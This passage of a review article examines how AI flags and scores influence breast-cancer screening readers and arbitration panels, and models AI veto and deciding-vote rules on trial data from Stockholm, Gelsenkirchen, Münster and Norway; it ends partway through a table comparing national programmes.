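The London arbitrators always knew which flags came from the AI. Other researchers have varied what readers see, and their experiments help separate three effects. Readers may accept a wrong AI opinion (automation bias), dismiss a correct one, or give too much weight to whichever opinion they see first, whether it came from software or a colleague (anchoring).

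Early research focused on automation bias. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists often followed wrong AI suggestions about how suspicious a mammogram was. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* summarises this work and adds that less experienced readers were more likely to do so. It also cites *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), in which radiologists missed 16% of cancers because of wrong AI information. But these experiments tested single readers, and a reader who settles a case after someone else has judged it may behave differently.

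### Second readers in Strasbourg

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to arbitration, because the person who saw the earlier opinion also made the final decision. The study used mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system did the first readings and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then read every case and could confirm a box, dismiss it or add their own. This produced 1,760 double readings, counting each breast separately.

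For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose whether each case came with the AI's boxes or a radiologist's. Separately, they randomised whether the second reader was told whose boxes they were. The AI's and radiologists' boxes looked the same. The second readers had a summary of the AI's accuracy and its typical mistakes, but no prior images.

The researchers set the AI's operating point so that it would catch about as many cancers as the average first reader. At that setting, the AI's sensitivity was 83.6%, compared with 84.3% for the radiologists, but its specificity was only 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. The table shows how often the first opinion was wrong and how the final decisions turned out.

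| First reader | First opinion wrong | Final decision wrong | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 26.0% | 19.2% | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 15.5% | 15.0% | 90.7% | 83.6% |

(The paper's abstract presents the final figures in the AI row as the AI's own performance, which makes the software look more accurate than it was.)

The second readers improved much more on the AI's opinions than on the radiologists', but the final decisions were still worse when the AI was the first reader. Sossavi and colleagues measured these two results separately. Their "total effect" compares the final decisions regardless of whether the first reader was right. The odds of a correct final decision were about a quarter lower when the AI was the first reader (odds ratio 0.75).

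The study's measure of reader behaviour compares cases in which the first opinions were equally right or equally wrong. In these cases, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first opinion came from the AI rather than a radiologist (2.14 in the results, 2.05 in the abstract). The two measures can give opposite results because the AI gave the second readers many more mistakes to correct. The second readers reduced the AI's error rate by about 7 percentage points, but would have had to reduce it by 11 to match the result with a radiologist first.

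The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper reports 446 wrong first opinions, while the error rates in the table imply about 365. Second readers agreed with the first opinion 92.8% of the time when it came from a radiologist and 80.3% of the time when it came from the AI, which does fit the general pattern.

### Suspicion of the AI, or easier mistakes?

Second readers may have corrected the AI more often than a human first reader because they distrusted it, or because its mistakes were easier to recognise. They dismissed 63% of its boxes around large harmless calcifications and 46% of those around small ones, but only 21% of those around benign masses. A radiologist would seldom flag a large, obviously harmless calcification, so a human first reader's false alarms were probably harder to reject. The AI's mistakes could still have been easier to spot even when the comparison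 covered only cases in which both first opinions were wrong.

Randomly disclosing who had read first gives better evidence of how readers treat the source itself. Second readers corrected an error in 13.6% of readings when they did not know who had read first, and in 19.1% when they did. These percentages are of all readings, not of errors, and match 60 and 84 corrections in 440 readings each. According to the abstract, the increase came from telling readers that the first opinion was the AI's. Knowing this apparently made them check it more carefully, the opposite of automation bias.

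But second readers also dismissed a correct AI flag in 13 readings, and never dismissed a cancer that a radiologist had flagged first. The published percentages work out to 29 missed cancers out of 196 with the AI first and 16 out of 172 with a radiologist first, counting each cancer once for every second reader who saw it. If second readers had upheld the 13 flags, final sensitivity with the AI first would have been about 92%, slightly higher than with a radiologist first, so the dismissals account for the whole difference in sensitivity.

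Readers do not seem to have made the 13 dismissals because they distrusted AI, since they knew the source of the flag in seven cases and did not know it in six. The cancers were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm, and some of the AI's boxes may have been too large or too small to draw attention to them. This supports the view that panels overrule some correct AI flags because the cancers are hard to see. However, 13 readings are too few to rule out an effect of knowing the source, especially as several may concern the same woman.

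The experiment could not measure anchoring, because the second readers always had a first opinion to look at. At an ordinary cancer prevalence, they would recall about 21% of women when the AI read first and 17% when a radiologist did, which is several times the usual rate and would be unacceptable in practice. The second readers had no prior images, which would probably have helped them dismiss more false alarms.

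### An AI all-clear can change more minds than an AI flag

In Strasbourg, second readers mainly had to decide how to handle the AI's false alarms. The Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how an AI that finds nothing suspicious influences readers. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. Two of them read each case separately, and two of the three then discussed every flagged case.

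In the second session, the readers could see the AI's overall score, its marks and the score for each mark during their individual readings and at the consensus discussion.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one reader | 444 (59%) | 352 (46%) |
| Recalled after consensus | 431 (57%) | 337 (44%) |
| Women with cancer recalled, of 379 | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
| Women without cancer cleared, of 379 | 255 (67%) | 326 (86%) |

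With AI, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women but also 23 fewer women with cancer. Individual readers changed a flag to a pass 168 times and a pass to a flag six times. Of the 168 withdrawn flags, 57 were for women with cancer, although the other reader could still send the case to discussion.

The radiologists had been flagging far more women than they would in ordinary screening, probably because they noticed how common cancer was in the sample. The AI was set to flag about as many healthy women as a typical radiologist does in ordinary screening. At that setting, it had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96% in this sample, and the radiologists' results moved towards those values.

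The Swedish researchers distinguish this shift from a general increase in mistakes. If an AI makes readers less willing to recall women, they miss more cancers but also raise fewer false alarms, and a programme might want that. If readers copy the AI's mistakes, both kinds of error can increase. The overall results look more like a shift in caution than copying, but the readers still dropped many correct suspicions.

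The two readers withdrew flags mainly when they were unsure. One withdrew 30% of flags rated at the lowest level of suspicion and the other withdrew 48%, but together they withdrew only seven flags at higher levels. The first reader changed 29% of flags on distorted tissue and 8% of those on calcifications. Cases that go to arbitration are often uncertain too, so an AI all-clear could influence decisions more there than it does for an obvious tumour.

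The study has little direct evidence about the consensus stage, however, because its panels recalled nearly every case the readers flagged. They dismissed 13 of 444 flagged cases without AI and 15 of 352 with it. Each time, the dismissed cases included 11 cancers, apparently different ones. With AI, the programme found 16 cancers it had missed before, but the readers had newly flagged at most five of them, so the other 11 must be the ones the panels had dismissed without AI.

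If these counts are right, seeing the AI's results was associated with 11 cancers gained and 11 lost at the discussion itself. The radiologists might have changed their minds about some cases without AI, but how many is unknown because they didn't read the mammograms a second time without it.

### What live programmes show to the panel

Live programmes differ in when they reveal the AI's result, and in whether an AI flag sends a case to the panel automatically.

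| Programme | During individual reading | At consensus | Sent to consensus without AI | Sent to consensus with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, AI replacing a reader | AI hidden | Score and marks | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Gelsenkirchen, AI as third reader | AI hidden | AI results available | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Southwest Sweden, AI support | Score first, marks later | Not described separately | 3.7% | 3.8% |
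| Germany, 12 sites, AI support | "Normal" labels and late alerts | Depends on software | 11.1% | 11.3% |

Consensus meetings became more common where an AI flag was enough to call one, but were about as frequent as before where a radiologist saw the AI's result first and decided whether to refer the case. Showing readers the AI's result earlier may therefore prevent some meetings, because a reader can dismiss a doubtful AI mark alone, but nobody else may then ever discuss that mark.

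In Gelsenkirchen, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A meeting of the two readers and a programme director then discussed every case that any of the three had flagged, with the AI's result available. The published totals make it possible to separate the decisions by who had flagged the case:

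| Who flagged the case | Discussed | Recalled | Consensus recall proportion | Cancers | PPV of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists only | 1,041 | 414 | 40% | 13 | 3.1% |
| AI only | 861 | 149 | 17% | 10 | 6.7% |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 275 | 76% | 92 | 33% |

As in Stockholm, the panels recalled a smaller share of AI-only flags than of flags raised only by radiologists, and a larger share of the women recalled after AI-only flags had cancer. But they recalled a much larger share of AI-only flags than the Stockholm panels, which recalled fewer than 5%. Panels' scepticism towards AI flags therefore varies, and may depend on the software, the threshold for a human flag and local habits. The difference in PPV between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance.

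The Gelsenkirchen panels recalled 40% of the cases that only radiologists had flagged, even though they knew the AI had cleared them. They might have recalled more if they had not known the AI's opinion. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that the score may have biased the decisions, and that learning the AI's results in meetings may have affected how radiologists read later cases. The panels could also see the AI's results when they made the 689 recalls that Lehnen and colleagues attribute to ordinary double reading.

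### Making deliberate use of bias in MASAI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southwest Sweden, showed radiologists the AI's score from the start because its researchers hoped it would influence them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues considered revealing the score only at consensus, which would have limited automation bias (*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). But they expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms if they knew a mammogram was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high-risk.

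Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms, and two read the 7.2% with the highest risk scores. Readers saw the risk score immediately but turned on the AI's marks only at the end of their reading. Readers in either group could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

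The AI-supported group had 2,023 consensus meetings and the other group had 1,958. The researchers had worried that radiologists would refer more cases if they had to consider the AI's marks or felt anxious about reading alone, but this did not happen. AI-supported screening found 338 cancers and led to 1,110 recalls, compared with 262 cancers and 1,027 recalls in the other group.

Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whose AI risk scores were in roughly the top 1%, although they had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In Lång and colleagues' earlier analysis, radiologists recalled 189 of 490 such women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

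The increase in cancers found was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to trust the AI as they saw the results of their recalls. But the difference between the earlier and later women could easily be chance, and the recall rate for the highest-risk women barely changed. It was 39% in the earlier part of the trial and about 40% in the later part (calculated by subtracting the earlier counts from the totals).

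Serious harm from automation bias seems less likely after the final results. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that AI-supported screening had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

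These results measure the effect of the whole arrangement, so they do not show how much the visible score contributed. Lång told Allegretto that her team was running the AI on the mammograms of the women screened without it, which would let the team compare how radiologists judge low-risk and high-risk mammograms with and without seeing the score.

### Alerts after a first opinion in Germany

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study at 12 German sites, AI software labelled a little over half of the mammograms "normal" before anyone read them. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the location of the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

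The alert appeared for 2,233 women in the AI-supported group, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077. Of these 1,077 women, 541 were eventually recalled and 204 had cancer. Readers therefore sometimes change an early opinion, at least when alerts are rare and often right. The outcomes for the women whose alerts radiologists rejected still need follow-up.

The "normal" label does not seem to have made radiologists more likely to dismiss suspicious findings. The software also classified the mammograms in the comparison group, but radiologists did not see the labels. Among mammograms classified as normal, 5.2% went to consensus and 1.2% were recalled when at least one reader used the AI viewer, compared with 5.1% and 1.1% when neither did. The comparison is rough because radiologists chose which viewer to use, and some used the AI viewer mainly for mammograms labelled normal.

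Some radiologists switched to the same software as their colleagues when a case might need discussion at the consensus meeting, because the viewing programs did not reliably display one another's annotations. The annotations a panel sees can therefore depend on which programs its members use.

### A Norwegian trial that sends high scores to consensus

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a randomised trial comparing the country's ordinary double reading with a combination of AI and radiologists.

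In the AI group of a Norwegian trial that began in November 2024, one radiologist reads mammograms with risk scores of 1 to 7 and two read those with scores of 8 to 10, according to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*. A case goes to consensus if a radiologist selects it or its AI score is above 9.8. MASAI used the same threshold to identify its highest-risk women, but the readers decided whether to refer them. The Norwegian trial is planned to include 150,000 women, and its main data collection was due to finish in November 2026.

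Automatic referral can reveal the AI's opinion even if the panel sees no score. If no radiologist selected a case, panel members can work out that the AI did. To hide the source in a trial, researchers would have to remove this clue, for example by mixing in some cases that neither a radiologist nor the AI had flagged.

### Which display choices have been tested

The most direct test of whether people should see AI before or after forming their own opinion was done outside breast screening. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's opinion alongside the image. The other had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion, and could then revise it.

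Participants who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis. They took no longer than those who saw the AI's opinion immediately, but were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Seeing the AI's opinion from the start improved accuracy only slightly, even though the AI was more accurate than the participants, because they also accepted some of its mistakes. Anchoring was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings.

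Panels asked to decide before seeing the AI's marks would therefore probably show less automation bias but dismiss more correct flags. The London pairs also looked at the images first, though without having to record a provisional decision, and they overruled 93 flags on women with cancer. The better order depends on whether a programme's panels more often follow wrong flags or reject correct ones.

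Nobody seems to have compared showing a consensus panel a box alone with showing it a box and a score. The Stockholm panels saw both and the London pairs saw only boxes, but the two studies also differed in their software, the women screened and the rules. Several programmes give each marked region its own score, which might help a panel choose between several marks. Sossavi and colleagues propose making confident marks more prominent or adding heat maps, but their experiment used identical boxes throughout.

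In *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) describes a different kind of confidence display, which indicates either that a positive or negative AI result is reliable or that readers should rely on their own judgement instead. In a small reader study, sensitivity was 95% with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The researchers say the method needs larger reader studies, and the published results concern individual readers rather than panels.

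Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested the effects of explaining the AI's suggestions and of how people are introduced to the software. In one experiment, participants watched a video about AI's strengths, its weaknesses or both, while a control group watched no video. Everyone then assessed the same 15 mammograms. Such training also matters for interpreting the Strasbourg results, because the second readers there had already learned about the AI's common mistakes.

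The AI in the study at 12 German sites combines scores from new and earlier mammograms when it can. The study did not test how much this affected consensus decisions. An experiment could test this by showing panels the same flagged cases with and without the AI's comparison, with the prior images available both times.

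## What happens when the AI itself settles the disagreement

A panel that sees an AI's opinion can follow or dismiss it. A programme could instead let the AI decide the cases on which two radiologists disagree. This would prevent a panel from dismissing the AI's correct flags, but also its false ones.

### Deciding vote, veto or ordering

If the AI has the deciding vote, it analyses each mammogram that one radiologist flagged and the other passed, and no third person looks at the images. The woman is recalled if the AI flags the mammogram and gets a normal result if it doesn't. This rule can recall healthy women whom a panel would have sent home, and it can send home a woman whose cancer one radiologist had spotted.

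With a veto, the panel meets as usual, but a recall it proposes goes ahead only if the AI's score reaches a chosen cutoff. The score can cover the whole examination or just the suspicious spot. A veto can only remove recalls, so it creates no false alarms, but it can cancel the recall of a woman with cancer.

The AI could also sort the cases, for example by putting the highest scores first, and leave every decision to the panel. The panel may then give low-scoring cases too little thought, because time is short or because their position makes them look harmless. In the Swedish reader study, radiologists withdrew 57 flags on women with cancer after seeing the AI's results. If a busy service stops discussing cases below a certain position and sends those women home, the AI's ranking decides those cases instead of the panel.

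### Accuracy on the disputed cases

An AI can be very accurate overall and still be a poor arbitrator. In ScreenTrustCAD, the two radiologists disagreed on whether to flag 2,490 of 54,991 women (4.5%). Software that judged every other woman correctly and guessed at random on these 2,490 would be right about 97.7% of the time, but it would be useless for settling disagreements. Software that always copied the first reader would be exactly as accurate as the first reader, but as an arbitrator it would settle every dispute in the first reader's favor, making the second reader pointless.

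The useful figures are the AI's results on the disputed cases alone. Suppose *C* of the disputed women have cancer and *H* do not, and the AI flags a share *a* of the women with cancer and a share *b* of the women without. A deciding vote then recalls *aC* + *bH* women and misses (1 − *a*)*C* cancers. The counts that Dembrower and colleagues published in 2025 give both shares for Stockholm:

| | Women with cancer whom the AI flagged | Women without detected cancer whom the AI passed |
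|---|---|---|
| All women | 217 of 235 (92%) | 51,971 of 54,756 (95%) |
| Women flagged by exactly one radiologist | 61 of 70 (87%) | 1,849 of 2,420 (76%) |

The AI flagged about 5% of all women without a detected cancer, but 24% of those on whom the radiologists disagreed, probably because features that make one radiologist suspicious are also more likely to look suspicious to software. If the AI had the deciding vote, it would recall 632 women, compared with about 188 if its overall rates held for the disputed cases.

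The detection of many cancers depends on these decisions. Of the cancers that the two Stockholm radiologists found, 32% were in women whom only one of them had flagged. In Norway, Martiniussen and colleagues found that 697 of 3,024 screen-detected cancers (23%) had discordant readings.

### What each rule would have done in Stockholm

The 2,490 disputed cases consist of 1,858 that the AI passed and 632 that it flagged. The panel recalled 263 women from the first group and found nine cancers. From the second it recalled 244 and found 61. These counts are enough to work out most of what the other rules would have done:

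| Rule for the 2,490 disputed cases | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel decides | 507 | 70 | 13.8% |
| The AI has the deciding vote | 632 | at least 61 | at least 9.7% |
| Recall needs both the panel and the AI | 244 | 61 | 25% |

With a deciding vote, the AI would have recalled 125 more women than the panel did, an increase of 25%. It would have missed the nine cancers it had not flagged, but it might have found others among the 388 women whom it flagged and the panel sent home. To offset the nine missed cancers, recalling those 388 women would have had to detect cancer in nine of them (2.3%).

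That is possible but far from certain. Among Norwegian women sent home by consensus meetings after a discordant reading, 1.3% were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Among London women whose AI flag was overruled by a panel, 3.9% had cancer within 39 months. At those rates, about five or 15 of the 388 women would have cancer. An assessment clinic would not have found all of these cancers early, and some might not have existed at the time of screening.

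The deciding vote would also have made 2,490 panel discussions unnecessary. If a discussion takes as much work as five reads, that saves the work of about 12,450 reads. But by the Norwegian estimate that assessing a recalled woman takes as long as 60 reads, the 125 additional recalls would add the equivalent of 7,500 reads at the assessment clinic, offsetting most of the saving.

Requiring both the panel and the AI to favour recall looks much better for workload, because recalls fall by 52%, from 507 to 244. The panel would also not need to discuss the 1,858 cases that the AI had passed, since it could not recall any of those women. However, this rule would miss nine of the 70 cancers, or one for every 28 false alarms avoided. Most of the nine were probably invasive, because the PPV for invasive cancer alone was about 3% among recalls based on one radiologist's flag.

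### Why the Stockholm comparison is only a rough guide

The women whom the panel did not recall had no further tests, so the AI could not have detected more of the cancers counted here than the panel did.

The panel's members could see the AI's scores, and some may have dismissed a case partly because the AI had passed it. If any of those cases were cancer, a panel working without AI might have found more than 70 cancers, and an AI veto would then have missed more than nine. A panel without AI would probably also have recalled more healthy women.

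The comparison also seems to leave out most women who reported a lump at screening. An arbitrator that judges only the images would be particularly risky for them. In the fuller 2023 data, the AI did not flag 23 of the 250 women whose cancers the radiologists found, compared with 18 of 216 in the 2025 analysis. Dembrower and colleagues write that software should not be the only initial reader unless the programme also considers earlier mammograms and clinical information such as symptoms. An AI arbitrator would need the same information, since the Stockholm panels had reviewed the women's medical histories.

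Nine lost cancers is also a small count, and a trial of this size could lose nine by chance if the average loss were anywhere from about four to 17.

The Stockholm researchers had chosen the AI's operating point for its role as one of two readers, with people checking its flags, rather than for a veto. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* notes that the right threshold depends on the AI's role. If the Norwegian programme directly recalled every woman with the AI's highest score of 10, its recall rate would be around 10%, two to four times the normal level. A veto needs a cutoff so low that hardly any cancers fall below it. In Stockholm, a lower cutoff would have cancelled fewer recalls and probably lost fewer than nine cancers.

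### Scoring the recalled lesions in Münster

An early study of AI at this stage, *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (2021), tested the lowest cutoff its software allowed. The researchers took 2,257 examinations from 2011 to 2013 that had led to recall after arbitration and calculated which recalls the AI would have cancelled. All the women had gone through assessment, unlike those the Stockholm panels sent home, and the researchers also looked for interval cancers over the next two years.

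One of the unit's screening readers located every recalled lesion again on the old mammograms. Of these 2,584 suspicious spots, 295 were malignant. An early version of Transpara then scored the lesions for likelihood of cancer. The displayed scores ranged from 27 to 95, and a lesion with no displayed score counted as 0. At the lowest cutoff, which the researchers set at 1, the AI cancelled a recall only if none of the lesions that had prompted it had a displayed score.

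| | Panel's recalls | After AI cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,257 | 1,649 |
| False-positive recalls | 1,969 | 1,377 |
| Sensitivity for malignant lesions | 96.7% | 91.1% |
| PPV of recall | 12.8% | 16.5% |

The AI would have avoided 30.1% of the false-positive recalls but left 16 women's cancers undiagnosed. The 17 malignant lesions it missed included ten invasive cancers, and the readers had given 15 of the 17 the lowest suspicion rating that led to recall. The AI missed none of the 44 malignant lesions that the readers had rated highly suspicious. The missed cancers were therefore mainly doubtful cases, which are the most likely to need arbitration. The sensitivity figures cover only women who were recalled, so they exclude any cancers in women who were not.

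The results depended heavily on the type of lesion. Among women with masses, 202 more had no false-positive findings, and the AI missed two of the 135 malignant lesions that the readers had found. Among women with calcifications, only 90 more had none, and the AI missed ten of 154. A veto for masses alone looks far better than a veto for all lesion types, though two missed lesions are too few to establish that it is safe.

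One case in the study also shows why it matters whether the software scores the lesion or the whole examination. The AI gave no score to the distorted tissue that turned out to be an invasive cancer, but it marked harmless calcifications elsewhere and gave the examination an overall score of 9 out of 10. A veto based on the lesion score would have cancelled the woman's recall, while one based on the examination score would have let it stand, but only because of the calcifications.

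Scoring by lesion still needs a person to point at the lesion. Transpara marked only 223 of the 295 malignant lesions on its own, and the reader had to click on the other 72 to see whether they had a score. If the unit had cancelled recalls for every lesion the software did not mark on its own, it would have missed all 72 instead of 17.

These results come from one screening unit and an old version of the software, and at least one author is affiliated with its maker, ScreenPoint Medical. The radiologists had used prior images where these existed, but the AI had none. The study did not run the AI on cases that the meetings had dismissed, so its results don't show what would happen if the AI had the deciding vote, which could recall some of those women. The researchers expected radiologists to use the score as guidance, not as an automatic rule.

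### Later evidence on a veto

In both the Stockholm trial and the Gelsenkirchen study by Lehnen and colleagues, the panel recalled some women whom only radiologists had flagged. An AI veto at each study's own operating point would have cancelled those recalls, although neither study was designed to test a veto.

| Setting | Recalls cancelled | Cancers lost | False alarms avoided per cancer lost |
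|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, flagged by one radiologist | 263 of 507 | 9 of 70 | 28 |
| Stockholm, flagged by one or both | 623 of 1,267 | 18 of 216 | 34 |
| Gelsenkirchen, flagged by one or both | 414 of 689 | 13 of 105 | 31 |
| Münster, all recalls in the study | 608 of 2,257 | 16 of 288 | 37 |

In each setting, about 3% of the women whose recall the AI would have cancelled had cancer, which is surprisingly consistent given the differences in software and cutoffs. That rate is low for recalled women, but it is about seven times the detection rate among all the women screened in Stockholm. A programme would have to decide whether sparing roughly 30 women a false alarm justifies delaying one woman's diagnosis.

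It would also need to know which cancers it was detecting late. Four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed in Gelsenkirchen were triple-negative, a type that lacks three common targets for drug treatment and tends to grow quickly. One was in a 65-year-old woman whom only one of the two radiologists had flagged. Her AI score was very low, so she would not have been recalled if the AI had held either a deciding vote or a veto.

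Lowering the Gelsenkirchen cutoff from 10 to 9 would have rescued eight of the 13 cancers. Three of the remaining five were triple-negative, and all three had appeared on the mammogram as plain masses. This is a reason to doubt that masses are a safe place for a veto, even though the Münster results pointed that way. (One of the five had a score of 10, but for a finding in the other breast, so a veto based on the whole examination would have spared it.)

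Software built to rule out cancer may do better. Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2024), in *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*, simulated a system that reads before the radiologists and clears every mammogram scoring below a very low threshold. For all other mammograms, they kept the radiologists' original decision. The system affects recalls as a veto would, because a woman the AI clears cannot be recalled.

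The researchers set the threshold to aim for 99% sensitivity because no radiologist would be there to catch a cancer the system missed. The system also used the woman's age and, where available, her prior mammograms and their assessments.

| Data | Radiologist-detected cancers kept | False-positive recalls avoided |
|---|---|---|
| First US institution | 95 of 95 | 31.1% |
| Second US institution | 322 of 322 | 11.9% |
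| UK | 550 of 552 | 17.1% |

In a programme where one recall in five finds cancer, 552 detected cancers would come with about 2,200 false alarms. Avoiding 17.1% of those would spare about 380 women a false alarm but miss two cancers, a much better ratio than in Stockholm or Germany. However, two cancers are too few for a reliable ratio, and the reduction in false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 30%. The developers had also trained the system on other women from the UK collection and the first US institution. The reduction was smallest at the second US institution, whose data they had kept entirely separate. Whiterabbit.ai, which is developing the system, funded the study.

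Data from Norway allow a more precise estimate of how many cancers fall below a given cutoff. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* ranked examinations by AI score and counted the screen-detected cancers among the lowest:

| Examinations classed as negative | Screen-detected cancers among them, of 5,977 |
|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 21 (0.4%) |
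| Lowest 70% | 107 (1.8%) |
| Lowest 80% | 200 (3.4%) |
| Lowest 90% | 423 (7.1%) |

A veto restricted to the lowest-scoring half would therefore have missed very few cancers. The number of recalls it would have prevented depends on the scores of the healthy women whom the panels recalled. If most of them also had high scores, the veto would have prevented few recalls.

These percentages cover all screen-detected cancers, and the share lost is likely to be higher among cases where the radiologists disagree. In Stockholm, the AI missed 13% of the cancers that only one radiologist had flagged, compared with 6% of those that both had flagged. A programme that wants to let the AI veto only disputed cases should therefore use those cases to set the cutoff.

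### No live test of an AI arbitrator

No prospective study seems to have let AI settle disagreements between human readers, though some news reports imply that one has. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026) states that Google's NHS evaluation "examined AI for arbitration when human readers disagreed" and that the software performed about as well as human arbitrators.

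In the study by Warren and colleagues, the AI replaced only the second reader. The two reading arrangements produced comparable results after people had arbitrated, so the study offers no evidence that software could replace the arbitrators.

Live programmes have so far used AI to send more cases to people rather than to settle them. Kheiron Medical Technologies' *Safe and effective integration of AI as supporting reader* (2022) proposed bringing in a second human reader when there is a disagreement with the AI, which is almost the reverse of having the AI arbitrate. Oberije and colleagues later simulated the same arrangement. In Kheiron's own simulation, it nearly halved the number of arbitrations. The Münster researchers note that German law requires people to read screening mammograms, which would be an obstacle to removing them altogether.

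A live test need not give the AI control over anyone's result. Panels could decide the discordant cases without seeing the AI's result, and the programme could recall every woman flagged by either the panel or the AI. Researchers would then know which of them had flagged each cancer, and would need later follow-up only for women neither had flagged. On the Stockholm counts, this would have meant recalling 895 of the 2,490 women instead of 507. The additional 388 recalls are 0.7% of all the women screened, a considerable burden in a programme that recalled about 2.5%.

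## Who makes the final decision and how it is recorded

In current screening programmes, AI can send a mammogram to arbitration, but people make the decision there. The programme's protocol determines who decides and whether one person can close a case alone. The law limits how much of the decision a programme could hand over to software. The people who make the decision are often not the ones held liable for a missed cancer.

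### Who may arbitrate in England

Under the NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, each service sets its own arbitration policy. This policy can cover women who reported a symptom at their appointment as well as flagged cases.

Under the guidance, a single arbitrator, or the person leading a panel, should take full part in assessment clinics and ideally have at least two years' experience in breast screening. Software can't work in an assessment clinic, so it would not qualify. The director of breast screening approves each arbitrator and reviews their results every year. Arbitrators need not be doctors. According to the Society of Radiographers, the role was once limited to qualified clinicians, but later guidance opened it to consultant radiographers.

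A single arbitrator can overrule either reader. If AI is the second reader, an arbitrator who dismisses an AI-only flag is agreeing with the first reader, so two people have judged the mammogram normal. If only the first reader flagged the mammogram, an arbitrator who dismisses the flag is agreeing with the AI. The woman is then not recalled, even though one of the two people who looked at her images flagged them.

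### What happens to disagreements in EDITH

A large British trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is now testing AI within these rules. The University of Cambridge announced on 23 November 2026 that the trial had started in Cambridgeshire (张, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua). It will extend to 30 screening sites and nearly 700,000 women. The NHS will change its procedures only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method.

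The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arrangements. The researchers randomly assign each clinic day to one of them:

- Two people read every mammogram, as they do now.
- One person reads the mammogram, and AI replaces the second reader.
- AI reads first and rates the likelihood of cancer as low or high. One person then reads the low-likelihood mammograms and two people read the others, all of them knowing the AI's rating.

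A third expert or a panel makes the final decision in disagreements about recall. When AI reads first, a very high AI score always sends the case to arbitration, even if the human readers saw nothing suspicious. A first reader who disagrees with the AI therefore can't close the case alone, though a single third expert can.

The entry also contains a promise that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This probably covers cases in which a reader or the AI has suggested a recall. It cannot mean that two people look at every mammogram, because if the AI rates one as low-likelihood and the only human reader passes it, the woman presumably gets a normal result.

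It is less clear what happens when the AI and the only human reader both flag a woman. Recalling her directly would leave the decision to one person, while asking for a second human opinion would add to the arbitrators' work. The AI and the first reader both flagged 1.6% of women at London centre 1, so the extra work could be considerable.

EDITH's result on recalls will depend heavily on its arbitrators. The researchers will accept at most two additional recalls per 1,000 women. Suppose the AI alone flags 50 women per 1,000. Panels would recall about two of them at Stockholm's rate of 4.6%, and more than eight at Gelsenkirchen's rate of 17%. The net increase would be smaller, because replacing the second reader also removes the recalls that only that reader would have prompted.

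The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a short set-up phase at each centre before the randomised comparison starts. Two experts read the mammograms as usual but may also consider the AI's result, so this phase is unsuitable as a baseline for how the centre arbitrated without AI. Women can opt out of AI reading, but if they do so after their appointment, the AI may already have influenced the decision.

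A study in Leeds was designed to bring AI in later, as a third independent read in cases that go to arbitration, according to ISRCTN's *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits*. EDITH gives the AI more influence, because the AI's flag can start an arbitration. Neither design reduces the need for human arbitrators, and the Royal College of Radiologists warned in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that EDITH would not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

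### Sweden, Norway and Germany

Programmes in these countries also leave the decision to people, but differ in how many must agree to dismiss an AI flag.

| Setting | Fewest people who read a mammogram | Who can dismiss the AI's suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, routine use | One | A meeting of radiologists |
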